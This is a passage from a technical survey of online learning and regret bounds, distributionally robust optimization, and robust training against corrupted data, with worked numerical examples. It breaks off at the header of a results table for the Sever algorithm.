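Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$L_H - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With a small $\eta$, Hedge is slow to abandon bad experts, and with a large one it overreacts to single rounds. The best balance is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \ln N}.$$

For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or about 0.011 per round. A loss of 1 reduces an expert's weight by about 4%. An expert that has lost 100 more than another has about 1/73 of the other's weight. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of $N$, having a million experts would raise the bound only to about 263.

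This choice of $\eta$ requires the learner to know $T$. If the learner does not know $T$, it can run the algorithm in periods of $1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$ rounds, restarting it and resetting $\eta$ at the start of each period. The bound is then at most about 3.4 times as large.

### A lower bound from coin flips

An opponent can force almost this much regret by choosing losses at random. Suppose it flips a fair coin for each expert in each round to decide whether the loss is 0 or 1. Past flips carry no information about future ones, so every learner has an expected total loss of $T/2$. Each expert's total is also $T/2$ on average, but with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}/2$, and regret is measured against the expert with the lowest total.

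With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, each expert's total has a standard deviation of 50, and the lowest of the ten totals is on average about 77 below 5,000. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 77, and at least one sequence of flips gives it at least that much regret. When both $N$ and $T$ are large, the luckiest expert's advantage approaches $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, so even the constant in Hedge's bound is optimal.

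With two experts, the opponent does better by flipping a single coin each round to decide which of them loses 1. This forces a regret of about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, or 40 in 10,000 rounds. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a learner can match this value for large $T$. Hedge's bound for two experts over the same 10,000 rounds is 59.

### Online gradient descent

When the choices form a continuous set, the learner can follow gradients. Let the choices be vectors in a convex set of diameter $D$, and let each loss be convex with a slope of at most $G$. In online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich analysed in 2003, the learner computes the gradient $g_t$ of the latest loss at its choice $\theta_t$, subtracts $\eta g_t$ from $\theta_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and projects the result to the nearest point $\theta_{t+1}$ in the set.

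To bound the regret, compare the learner with any fixed choice $u$ in the set. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, so

$$\|\theta_{t+1} - u\|^2 \le \|\theta_t - u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (\theta_t - u) + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2.$$

A convex function lies above its tangents, which means that $\ell_t(\theta_t) - \ell_t(u) \le g_t \cdot (\theta_t - u)$. So if the learner does much worse than $u$ in some round, the step moves it closer to $u$. This can't happen often, because the learner was never more than $D$ away. Summing over the rounds cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

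$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(\ell_t(\theta_t) - \ell_t(u)\big) \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2},$$

which is $DG\sqrt{T}$ when $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$. In the guessing game with absolute instead of squared error, $D$ and $G$ are both 1, so the regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100. Orabona uses coin flips again to show that no algorithm can guarantee less than about $0.35\,DG\sqrt{T}$. AdaGrad, a forerunner of the optimizer Adam, applies the same analysis to each coordinate separately.

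Squared error curves upward everywhere, and a learner can exploit this by using step sizes proportional to $1/t$. In the original guessing game, a step size of $1/(2t)$ reproduces the running average, which has logarithmic regret.

For some sets, projection takes much more computation than finding the point of the set that minimizes a linear function. A projection-free algorithm that Hazan and Kale published in 2012 needs only one such minimization per round, but its regret bound is of order $T^{3/4}$. Until October 2026, it was not known whether better tuning could improve on this. Weibel, Koolen and colleagues (2026) then proved that with $m$ minimizations per round, no algorithm can guarantee regret of smaller order than $T^{3/4}m^{-1/4}$, and they gave a method that achieves this order for $m$ up to $T$. For 10,000 rounds and one minimization per round, this is 1,000 before constants,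 compared with $\sqrt{T} = 100$. The lower bound holds only in very high dimension. To cover every kind of learner, the proof needs on the order of $(mT)^{7/2}$ dimensions, or $10^{14}$ in this example.

In online inverse linear optimization, a learner watches someone make optimal choices and tries to infer the linear objective behind them. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) proves that the lowest achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, regardless of the number of rounds. The constant in the upper bound is $2^{21}$, about two million, though the paper does not try to reduce it.

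### Follow-the-regularized-leader

Hedge and online gradient descent are both versions of follow-the-leader with a penalty that keeps the leader from jumping. Follow-the-regularized-leader chooses

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell_s(\theta) + \frac{1}{\eta} R(\theta) \right],$$

where the regularizer $R$ is usually a strongly convex function. If the choices are probabilities over experts and $R$ is the negative entropy $\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, the minimizer gives each expert a probability proportional to $e^{-\eta}$ raised to its total past loss, which is Hedge. If $R$ is $\|\theta\|^2/2$ and tangents replace the losses, the result is online gradient descent, as long as the choices stay inside the set and no projection is needed.

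In the example where follow-the-leader lost almost 10,000 over 10,000 rounds, the regularizer $\theta^2/2$ with $\eta = 0.02$ keeps every choice within 0.01 of zero. The learner still moves the wrong way each time, but its total loss is only about 100.

*The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven et al., 2018) derives online gradient descent from exponential weights, the update that Hedge uses, by applying that update to a continuum of experts with a normal prior and taking the mean of the resulting distribution.

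### Two learners prove the minimax theorem

In von Neumann's minimax theorem, $\min_f \max_g L(f,g) = \max_g \min_f L(f,g)$, the only part that needs proof is that the left side is no larger than the right. Let both players use Hedge against each other for $T$ rounds. Write $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ for their average probabilities and $v$ for the average loss per round. The learner's regret $\text{Reg}_1$ is small, so $v$ is close to the best it could have done against $\bar g$:

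$$v \le \min_f L(f, \bar g) + \frac{\text{Reg}_1}{T} \le \max_g \min_f L(f,g) + \frac{\text{Reg}_1}{T}.$$

The opponent wants the loss to be high and also has small regret, so

$$v \ge \max_g L(\bar f, g) - \frac{\text{Reg}_2}{T} \ge \min_f \max_g L(f,g) - \frac{\text{Reg}_2}{T}.$$

Together these show that the left side of the theorem exceeds the right by at most $(\text{Reg}_1 + \text{Reg}_2)/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows.

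The proof also gives an algorithm for finding near-optimal strategies. In the earlier table of regrets for models A and B, the entries run from 0 to 4 and the value of the game is 12/7. After 10,000 rounds, each player's regret is at most 236, so the average probabilities are optimal to within 0.05. This guarantee applies only to the averages. Orabona gives an example in which two players run gradient descent on $(x-5)(y-5)$, and their averages converge to the saddle point at $(5,5)$ but their actual choices do not.

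Boosting, a method for combining weak classifiers into a strong one, is a game of this kind. Suppose that for any weighting of 1,000 training examples, one can find a simple classifier with a weighted error of at most 40%. One player runs Hedge over the examples, raising the weight of those that the latest classifier got wrong. The other player responds with a new classifier for the new weights. The regret bound implies that after 346 rounds, more than half of the classifiers agree with the label of any given example, so their majority vote reproduces every training label, including any that are wrong.

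### From regret to random data

A regret bound also gives a guarantee for ordinary training. Draw $T$ examples independently from a distribution $P$, run an online algorithm over them once, and return the average $\bar\theta$ of its choices. If the loss is convex, then for any fixed $u$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_P(\bar\theta)] \le R_P(u) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}_T(u)]}{T},$$

where $\text{Regret}_T(u)$ is the regret relative to $u$. The learner commits to $\theta_t$ before it sees example $t$, so its expected loss on that example equals the risk of $\theta_t$. Convexity ensures that the risk of the average is no higher than the average of the risks.

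This step, online-to-batch conversion, turns online gradient descent into stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. The expected risk of stochastic gradient descent is within $DG/\sqrt{T}$ of the best. For general convex losses, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, so a method designed for an opponent has nearly the best possible guarantee in this setting. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) extends the idea and derives bounds on the gap between training and test performance for other learning methods.

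### What an opponent can cost

An opponent can make an easy classification problem impossible. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "yes" for every number at or above an unknown threshold. If a learner picks any threshold that fits $n$ random labelled examples, its error rate is at most $\ln(2/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 examples, the bound is about 0.5% with 99% confidence.

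In the online setting, the opponent can first ask about 0.5 and declare the learner's answer wrong. If the correct label was "yes", the threshold is at most 0.5 and the next question is 0.25. If it was "no", the next question is 0.75. The opponent can keep halving the interval, and some threshold always fits all the labels so far. The learner is wrong in every round, although the best threshold in hindsight makes no mistakes. A learner that randomizes is still wrong half the time on average if the opponent chooses each label by a coin flip.

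The Littlestone dimension measures this vulnerability. It is defined using a tree of questions, in which each answer determines the next question. The dimension of a class of rules is the depth of the deepest complete tree for which every sequence of answers fits some rule in the class. Nick Littlestone showed in 1988 that if some rule in the class is always right, this depth equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. For thresholds on a line, it is infinite. Learning from random examples depends instead on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, where the questions must be fixed in advance. For thresholds this is 1, since no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no".

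The impossibility result depends on the thresholds having unlimited precision. If there are only 1,024 possible thresholds, a learner can predict by majority vote among those consistent with the labels seen so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes.

### Limits of the guarantees

The bound for gradient descent relies on convexity, which the loss of a neural network lacks. Hedge does not need convexity, so a learner could cover the parameter space with a fine grid and treat every grid point as an expert, with regret of order $\sqrt{dT\ln T}$ for $d$ parameters. But even with two values per parameter, a network with 1,000 parameters would need about $10^{301}$ experts. Zhuang (2022), in *Adaptive Strategies in Non-Convex Optimization*, notes that finding the global minimum of a general nonconvex function is NP-hard, so theorists usually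 settle for finding points where the gradient is close to zero.

Regret bounds can still help to find such points if the online learner chooses the parameter updates instead of the parameters. *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) uses this approach to prove the first convergence rate for the original form of Adam on functions that are neither convex nor smooth. The proof requires multiplying the learning rate by a random number at each step, which practitioners don't do. The error bound shrinks as $T^{-2/13}$, so halving the bound takes about 90 times as many steps, compared with four times as many for convex losses.

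Low regret also means little if the fixed comparator is poor. When the numbers in the guessing game alternate between 0 and 1, a learner who always guesses 0.5 has no regret, but loses 0.25 a round on a predictable sequence. Some algorithms compete with a changing sequence of choices, though their regret bounds grow with the total distance between successive choices. A richer set of fixed choices also helps, because the best single neural network is much harder to match than the best single number.

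Finally, regret takes the sequence of losses as given, even if the learner's own choices shaped it. Suppose there are two options, and both have zero loss in the first round. The opponent secretly marks the one that the learner is more likely to pick first. If the learner picks it, both options have a loss of 1 in every later round; otherwise both have a loss of 0. The learner's regret is zero because the two options always have the same loss. But with probability at least 1/2, the learner's total loss is $T-1$ when a different first choice would have made it zero.

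Policy regret captures this loss by comparing the learner's total loss with what it would have been if the learner had made one fixed choice from the start. The example shows that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Low policy regret is possible if the losses depend only on the last few choices, since the learner can then switch rarely and let the effects of earlier choices fade. This condition may not hold in reinforcement learning, where an update can affect the data that a model generates for the rest of training.

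## Theorems on uncertain distributions

In online learning the opponent chooses each case in turn, whereas in distributionally robust optimization (DRO) it chooses once, picking a test distribution from the ambiguity set. The protection therefore depends on how the developer defines that set. If the set is too small, it leaves out the shift that later occurs, and if it is too large, the developer trains the model for test data that will never arrive.

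### Origins in operations research

DRO began with a stocking problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning, sells them during the day and throws away the rest. In 1958 Herbert Scarf supposed that the vendor knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand, and looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution that fits them. The solution, which *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model* calls a classical result in inventory management, has a closed form. For a unit cost $c$ and a price $p$, the vendor should order

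$$q = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right).$$

If papers cost 1 and sell for 4, and demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the order is about 112, which guarantees an expected profit of 265. If the guaranteed profit were negative, the vendor should order nothing. A vendor who knew that demand was normal would order about 113.

The worst distribution for the order of 112 has only two values: demand is 88 with probability 3/4 and 135 with probability 1/4. Critics have called the model too conservative because real demand does not look like this. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, reply that the order quantity matters in practice. At every price, that quantity is also the best order for a more familiar distribution of demand, a rescaled Student t-distribution with two degrees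 of freedom, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails.

Kuhn and colleagues trace a second line of work to Soyster, who in 1973 proposed dropping probabilities and guarding against the worst single outcome in a set. This approach, called robust optimization, was long neglected but grew quickly from the late 1990s. It treats every outcome in the set alike, however improbable, so its decisions can be too cautious. DRO keeps the probabilities but doesn't rely on any one distribution. Early work on DRO mostly followed Scarf in fixing a few moments of the distribution. In the 2010s, researchers turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data.

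### Four ambiguity sets

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still takes moment sets, φ-divergence balls and Wasserstein balls as the standard families. Machine learning also often uses mixtures of named groups. Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 house sales and trains a model to predict price from floor area.

A moment set contains every distribution with a given mean and, usually, a given covariance matrix. It includes a market where almost all houses are alike and a few are palaces, if the mean and covariance are unchanged. It excludes a general rise in prices, since that changes the mean. Delage and Ye relaxed the restriction in 2010 by letting the mean and covariance vary within limits wide enough to contain the true values with a chosen probability. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set never narrows to the true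 distribution, no matter how much data the developer collects. For a linear model with squared error, the mean and covariance determine the risk, so if both are known exactly, every distribution in the set gives the same risk and DRO changes nothing.

A φ-divergence ball contains the distributions that one can reach by reweighting the data moderately. Let $\hat{P}$ give each of the $n$ training examples a weight of $1/n$, let another distribution $P$ give them weights $p_i$, and write $s_i = np_i$ for the ratio of new to old weight. The ball of radius $r$ requires

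$$D_\phi(P, \hat{P}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(s_i) \le r,$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1) = 0$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses $\phi(s) = s\log s - s + 1$, and the χ² divergence uses $\phi(s) = (s-1)^2$. With either of them, the opponent can make large houses more common if the data contain some, but cannot add a house that is not in the data. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists this among the shortcomings of divergence balls.

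The restriction arises because both functions grow faster than linearly, so any weight on a new example makes the divergence infinite. For total variation, $\phi(s) = |s-1|/2$ grows only linearly, so the ball lets the opponent move a share $r$ of the weight to any conceivable example. The worst case is then infinite if the loss has no upper limit. Much of the literature avoids this by forbidding new examples.

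A Wasserstein ball measures how far the opponent has to move the data. If the two distributions are piles of sand, a transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much sand goes from each point $\hat{Z}$ to each point $Z$, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P, \hat{P}) = \min_\gamma \left(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d(Z, \hat{Z})^p]\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ and a radius of 5 square metres, the opponent can change every floor area by 5 square metres, or a tenth of them by 50 square metres. The resulting houses need not appear in the data. If $p$ is infinite, no example can move farther than the radius, and DRO becomes adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst small perturbation of each input. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius of zero gives the ordinary average, while a radius as large as the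 greatest distance between any two possible cases gives classical robust optimization.

The distance $d$ has to reflect which changes are plausible. This is easy for floor areas and hard for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite may preserve it.

Group DRO allows every mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$ of named groups, for example the city's districts. The risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the groups' risks, so the opponent does best to put all the weight on the worst group, and the developer minimizes

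$$\max_g \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

A district with 1% of past sales may make up all future sales. A KL ball would need a radius of 4.6 to include that shift, and a χ² ball would need a radius of 99. But balls that large would also let the opponent put all the weight on the 1% of houses with the highest losses, wherever they are. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) argues for defining the uncertainty set by groups instead, because training against a large divergence ball can prepare a model for implausible distributions. The developer must know each training example's group, but the model does not need group labels at test time.

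| Ambiguity set | A shift it includes | A shift it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Known mean and covariance | A few palaces among identical houses | A general rise in prices |
| KL or χ² ball | More of the large houses in the data | Any house not in the data |
| Wasserstein ball | Slightly larger houses than any in the data | Most houses doubling in size |
| Mixtures of districts | All sales in one district | New types of house within a district |

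### Duality

Nobody can check every distribution in a ball at each step of training. Duality replaces the maximum over distributions with a minimum over one or two numbers, which the developer can minimize together with the model's parameters. For a φ-divergence ball that excludes new examples,

$$\max_{D_\phi(P,\hat{P}) \le r} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \min_{\lambda \ge 0,\, \eta} \left\{ \eta + \lambda r + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\!\left[\phi^*\!\left(\frac{\ell - \eta}{\lambda}\right)\right] \right\},$$

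where $\phi^*(t) = \max_s \{st - \phi(s)\}$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of divergence, and $\eta$ makes the new weights sum to one.

For example, suppose four equally likely losses are 1, 1, 1 and 5, with a mean of 2. The simplest restriction on the opponent is a cap on the ratio, $s_i \le 1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, no example may have more than twice its original weight. The opponent doubles the weight of the 5 to one half and leaves the other half on the 1s, so the worst case is 3, the average of the worst half of the losses. With $\alpha = 1/4$, the opponent can put all the weight on the 5, so the worst case is 5, the average of the worst quarter.

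In general, a cap of $1/\alpha$ gives the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Its dual formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[\max(\ell - \eta, 0)] \right\}.$$

The formula holds because the ratios average to one, so for any $\eta$ the reweighted loss is $\eta$ plus the average of $s_i(\ell_i - \eta)$. That average would be largest if the opponent set $s_i = 1/\alpha$ wherever the loss exceeds $\eta$ and $s_i = 0$ elsewhere, so the expression in braces is an upper bound on the reweighted loss. The opponent can reach this bound at the best $\eta$, which is the threshold between the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses and the rest. In the example with $\alpha = 1/2$, the threshold is 1 and the formula gives $1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$. A model trained on CVaR learns only from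 examples with losses above the threshold.

Financial economists arrived at similar sets of distributions by studying how to measure risk. In 1999, Artzner and co-authors set out axioms for a sensible measure of financial risk. Kuhn and colleagues explain that any measure that satisfies these axioms and a continuity condition equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

For the KL ball, $\phi^*(t) = e^t - 1$. Minimizing over $\eta$ leaves

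$$\max_{\text{KL}(P,\hat{P}) \le r} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \min_{\lambda > 0} \left\{ \lambda r + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right] \right\}.$$

The second term is a log-mean-exponential, which moves smoothly from the maximum loss toward the average loss as $\lambda$ increases. The opponent's weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, which are Hedge's exponential weights with the sign reversed because this opponent maximizes the loss. The formula requires $\mathbb{E}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ to be finite for some $\lambda$, which holds for a finite data set but can fail for a heavy-tailed reference distribution.

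These balls can all lead to the same worst case in the example, with half of the weight on the loss of 5 and a sixth on each loss of 1, but the size that produces it differs:

| Ball | Worst-case loss | Size at which it equals 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most $1/\alpha$ | Average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ | $\alpha = 1/2$ |
| Kullback–Leibler | $\min_\lambda \{\lambda r + \lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]\}$ | $r = 0.144$ |
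| χ² | Mean plus $\sqrt{r\,\text{Var}(\ell)}$, if $r$ is small | $r = 1/3$ |
| Total variation, no new examples | Weight $r$ moves from the lowest losses to the highest | $r = 1/4$ |

Training on small batches can bias estimates of these objectives. If a developer computes the log-mean-exponential separately for batches of one example, the logarithm cancels the exponential, leaving the ordinary average loss. For CVaR with $\alpha = 1/2$, the worst half of a random batch of two from the four losses averages 2.75, below the true value of 3. The dual formula for CVaR avoids this bias if the developer keeps one $\eta$ across all batches and updates it along with the model. The estimates can still be noisy, because only a fraction of the examples contribute to each step. Kuhn and colleagues report that stochastic gradient methods applied directly to divergence duals are known to be unstable, which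 led researchers to treat the problem as a game instead.

### Worst cases as penalties

Some of these formulas amount to an ordinary average plus a penalty. For the χ² ball, $\phi^*(t) = t + t^2/4$ as long as $t \ge -2$, and the general dual reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[\ell] + \sqrt{r\,\text{Var}_{\hat{P}}(\ell)}.$$

This is an upper bound at any radius. It is exact when the weights it implies are all nonnegative, that is, when $\sqrt{r/\text{Var}(\ell)}$ times the gap between the mean and the lowest loss is at most 1. The four losses have a variance of 3 and the lowest is 1 below the mean, so the formula is exact up to $r = 3$. At that radius it gives $2 + 3 = 5$, and all the weight is on the loss of 5.

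Other smooth divergences behave the same way when the ball is small. Kuhn and colleagues prove that if the loss is bounded and $\phi$ is scaled so that $\phi''(1) = 2$, as it is for χ², the formula holds up to an error that shrinks faster than $\sqrt{r}$. KL has $\phi''(1) = 1$, so its penalty is $\sqrt{2r\,\text{Var}(\ell)}$. For $r = 0.144$ this gives 2.93 in the example, close to the true 3. Some papers define χ² with a factor of one half, so radii from different papers may not be comparable. Researchers call this "variance regularization", although the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation. The variance itself appears if the opponent has no fixed radius and instead maximizes the expected loss minus $\lambda$ times the χ² divergence. The penalty is then $\text{Var}(\ell)/(4\lambda)$, again provided that no weight would be negative.

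Adding the standard deviation to the average loss, instead of using DRO, penalizes unusually good results as well as bad ones. With $r = 12$, the penalized loss for 1, 1, 1, 5 is $2 + 6 = 8$. A model with losses of 5, 5, 5, 5 is worse on the first three examples and no better on the fourth, yet its penalized loss is only 5. DRO does not favor the second model, since the worst case is 5 for both. DRO also keeps convex problems convex, whereas minimizing a mean plus a variance can be NP-hard even when every loss is convex.

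For the Wasserstein ball with $p = 1$, the penalty depends on how steeply the loss can change. If moving an example by one unit of distance changes its loss by at most $L$ (the Lipschitz constant), then

$$\max_{W_1(P,\hat{P}) \le r} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[\ell] + rL,$$

because the opponent can move the data by only $r$ on average. Suppose the model for house prices adds 2,000 euros per square metre and the loss is the absolute error. With a radius of 5 square metres, the worst-case error exceeds the average error on the training data by 10,000 euros. The bound is exact here, since a change of 5 square metres in the right direction adds 10,000 euros to the error on any house.

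The bound is also exact for logistic regression when the opponent can move the features anywhere but cannot change the labels. The worst-case loss is then the average loss plus $r\|\theta\|_*$, where the norm depends on how the developer measures distance. Euclidean distance gives the Euclidean norm of the coefficients. If distance is the largest change in any one feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the lasso, a standard method for fitting sparse models. Statisticians had used such penalties for decades to prevent overfitting. For a convex loss, a penalty on the squared norm, such as weight decay, generally produces the same family of models as a penalty on the norm. A developer who fits a logistic regression with weight decay is therefore solving a DRO problem for some radius. The equivalence does not hold for deep networks, where the loss is not convex and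 the norm of the weights is not the Lipschitz constant.

Squared error has no Lipschitz constant on an unbounded space. With $p = 1$, the opponent can move one data point in a million by a million times the radius, and the mean squared error grows without limit as the opponent moves fewer points farther. Using $p = 2$ fixes this because it counts each move by the square of its distance. For a linear model whose features can move, the worst-case root-mean-square error is then the error on the training data plus $r\|\theta\|_*$.

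For other losses, a more general dual formula applies:

$$\max_{W_p(P,\hat{P}) \le r} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{\lambda r^p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_z\left[\ell(\theta, z) - \lambda\, d(z, z_i)^p\right]\right\}.$$

The method replaces each example with the point that maximizes the loss minus a penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the distance moved. Finding that point is generally hard for a neural network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi showed in 2018 that it becomes tractable for smooth losses if the developer fixes a large $\lambda$ and uses squared Euclidean distance, because the inner problem is then concave. With a large $\lambda$, however, the method protects only against small shifts.

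### Choosing the radius

In much of the theory, the radius is chosen to allow for sampling error. If the ball contains the true distribution with probability 95%, then with the same probability every model's true risk is at most its worst-case risk over the ball. The guarantee holds for all models at once, however complex they are.

A Wasserstein ball around the data must be very large to contain the true distribution. In $d > 2$ dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between the two shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, because a finite sample leaves wide gaps in a high-dimensional space that the transport plan has to fill. This rate is essentially the best possible. Halving the radius requires $2^d$ times as many examples, which is about 1,000 times as many for 10 features and $10^{30}$ times as many for 100. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.91, whereas $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01. If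 the true distribution is continuous, no KL or χ² ball around a finite data set contains it at any radius.

Later analyses avoid this by requiring only that the worst-case loss be at least as high as the true risk for the models under consideration. The ball does not have to contain the true distribution. A linear model depends on the features only through one weighted sum, so the relevant distance is one-dimensional and a radius of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough. If the model depends on $k > 2$ such sums, the radius is of order $n^{-1/k}$. Kuhn and colleagues also describe bounds by Duchi and Namkoong for χ² balls and by Gao for Wasserstein balls, which have a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for any class of models of limited complexity.

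For a single fixed model and $r = 3.84/n$, the worst-case loss over the χ² ball is the mean loss plus 1.96 standard deviations divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. If 10,000 examples have losses of 1 and 5 in the proportions above, the added penalty is 0.034. Blanchet and Shapiro showed in 2023 that a penalty that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ becomes negligible relative to the sampling noise, while one that shrinks more slowly dominates it.

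A radius chosen in this way goes to zero as the data grow. With a trillion independent examples, the same penalty would be about 0.000003. If sampling error were the only concern, a developer with that much data would have almost no reason to use DRO. Protection against a change in the distribution needs a radius that does not shrink, and the developer cannot work out how large it should be from training data collected before the change. Choosing it requires either examples from the new distribution or a judgement about which shifts are plausible. Too large a radius makes the data irrelevant. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal proved in 2012 that as the Wasserstein radius grows, the robust investor ends up splitting the money equally among all assets, whatever their past returns.

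### Group DRO as a game

Group DRO has no radius, but the maximum over groups is awkward to optimize. Training on whichever group currently has the highest loss resembles follow-the-leader, which reacts too sharply to small changes. When the model improves on one group, another becomes the worst, and training jumps back and forth. Sagawa and colleagues observed instability in an earlier algorithm of this kind and replaced the jumps with gradual changes in the groups' weights.

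Their method is Hedge with the sign reversed. In the minimax problem

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_{g=1}^m q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta, Z)],$$

an opponent holds a weight $q_g$ for each of the $m$ groups and wants the loss to be high. The weights start out equal, and each step of training does the following:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for every group, and then draw a training example $z$ from it.
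2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta, z)}$ and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Move the model downhill on that example in proportion to the group's weight, replacing $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta, z)$.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1 and 5, and each is drawn once per round with $\eta_q = 0.1$. After one round, the weight of the harder group rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, it would be 0.88 after five rounds. But the model now learns mostly from the harder group, so that group's loss falls and its weight stops rising. Sagawa and colleagues found that training took less than 5% longer than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

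The guarantee follows from the regret bounds, by the same argument that proves the minimax theorem. Assume that the loss is convex and lies between 0 and $B$, and that both players see every group's exact risk in each round. The opponent's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $B\sqrt{(T/2)\ln m}$, and the model's regret under gradient descent is at most $DG\sqrt{T}$, where $D$ is the diameter of the parameter set and $G$ the largest slope. The average $\bar\theta$ of the model's parameters over all rounds then satisfies

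$$\max_g R_g(\bar\theta) \le \min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta) + \frac{DG + B\sqrt{(\ln m)/2}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $R_g$ is the risk on group $g$. The number of groups appears only inside a logarithm.

Sampling one example at a time takes much less computation per step, but the guarantee is weaker. The bound that Sagawa and colleagues prove also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but with an additional factor of $m$. For ten groups, with losses and slopes of at most 1 and parameters within a distance of 1 from the origin, the full-information bound is 0.03 after 10,000 steps. The sampling bound is 1.15, which is uninformative because the losses cannot exceed 1. The sampling bound falls to 0.11 after a million steps.

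When the loss is convex, the game has an equilibrium at a fixed set of group weights, and the robust model also minimizes the average loss under those weights. They correspond to Wald's least favourable prior. A developer who knows the weights can find the robust model by ordinary training on a reweighted data set. The right weights are rarely obvious, and the common rule of thumb of giving every group the same total weight may put too much weight on a group that is small but easy.

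Without convexity, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points, in which the robust model has a loss of 0.6 on both, but every choice of weights favours a model with a loss of 1 on one of them. This can happen if there are two such models, each with a loss of 0 on the point where the other has a loss of 1. For any weights, one of the two then has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, which is lower than the robust model's 0.6. Choosing between them by a coin flip would give an expected loss of 0.5 on each point, also better than the robust model. But a developer usually wants a single network, and averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their losses.

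The group DRO algorithm can still train neural networks, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. It also minimizes the worst-group loss on the training data, so if a network can fit every training example perfectly, group DRO can return the ERM solution. DoReMi, which chooses data mixtures for pretraining, uses the same multiplicative update but raises the weight of domains with high excess loss.

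## Experiments with corrupted training data

In the contamination model, the harm that bad data can do depends on their share $\varepsilon$ of the data set. An attacker therefore needs ten times as many bad examples to do the same damage to a data set ten times as large. Early tests of robust estimators on real data measured corruption as a share. Experiments on language models have since found attacks for which the share hardly matters.

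### Early tests on real data

In 1997, Huber complained that recent robust methods could not handle even a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns. In 2017, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* tested the filter on a well-known genetic data set. The filter removes points that lie too far out along the direction of largest variance. A 2008 study had shown that plotting Europeans by the two main directions of variation in their genes roughly reproduces the map of Europe. A small number of corrupted samples ruined the resemblance, and the filter restored it where many other proposed methods failed. The filter had to be tuned first, because a direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers.

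*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extended the filter from estimating means to training models. The algorithm first trains a model in the ordinary way and computes the gradient of the loss for each training example at the fitted parameters. These gradients sum to roughly zero. Outliers that have distorted the model must therefore have large gradients in a common direction, which the many small gradients of the good examples offset. Sever applies the filter to the gradients to remove outliers, then retrains, and repeats both steps until the filter removes no more examples.

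| Task | Share corrupted | Error without corruption | Error with other defences | Error with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
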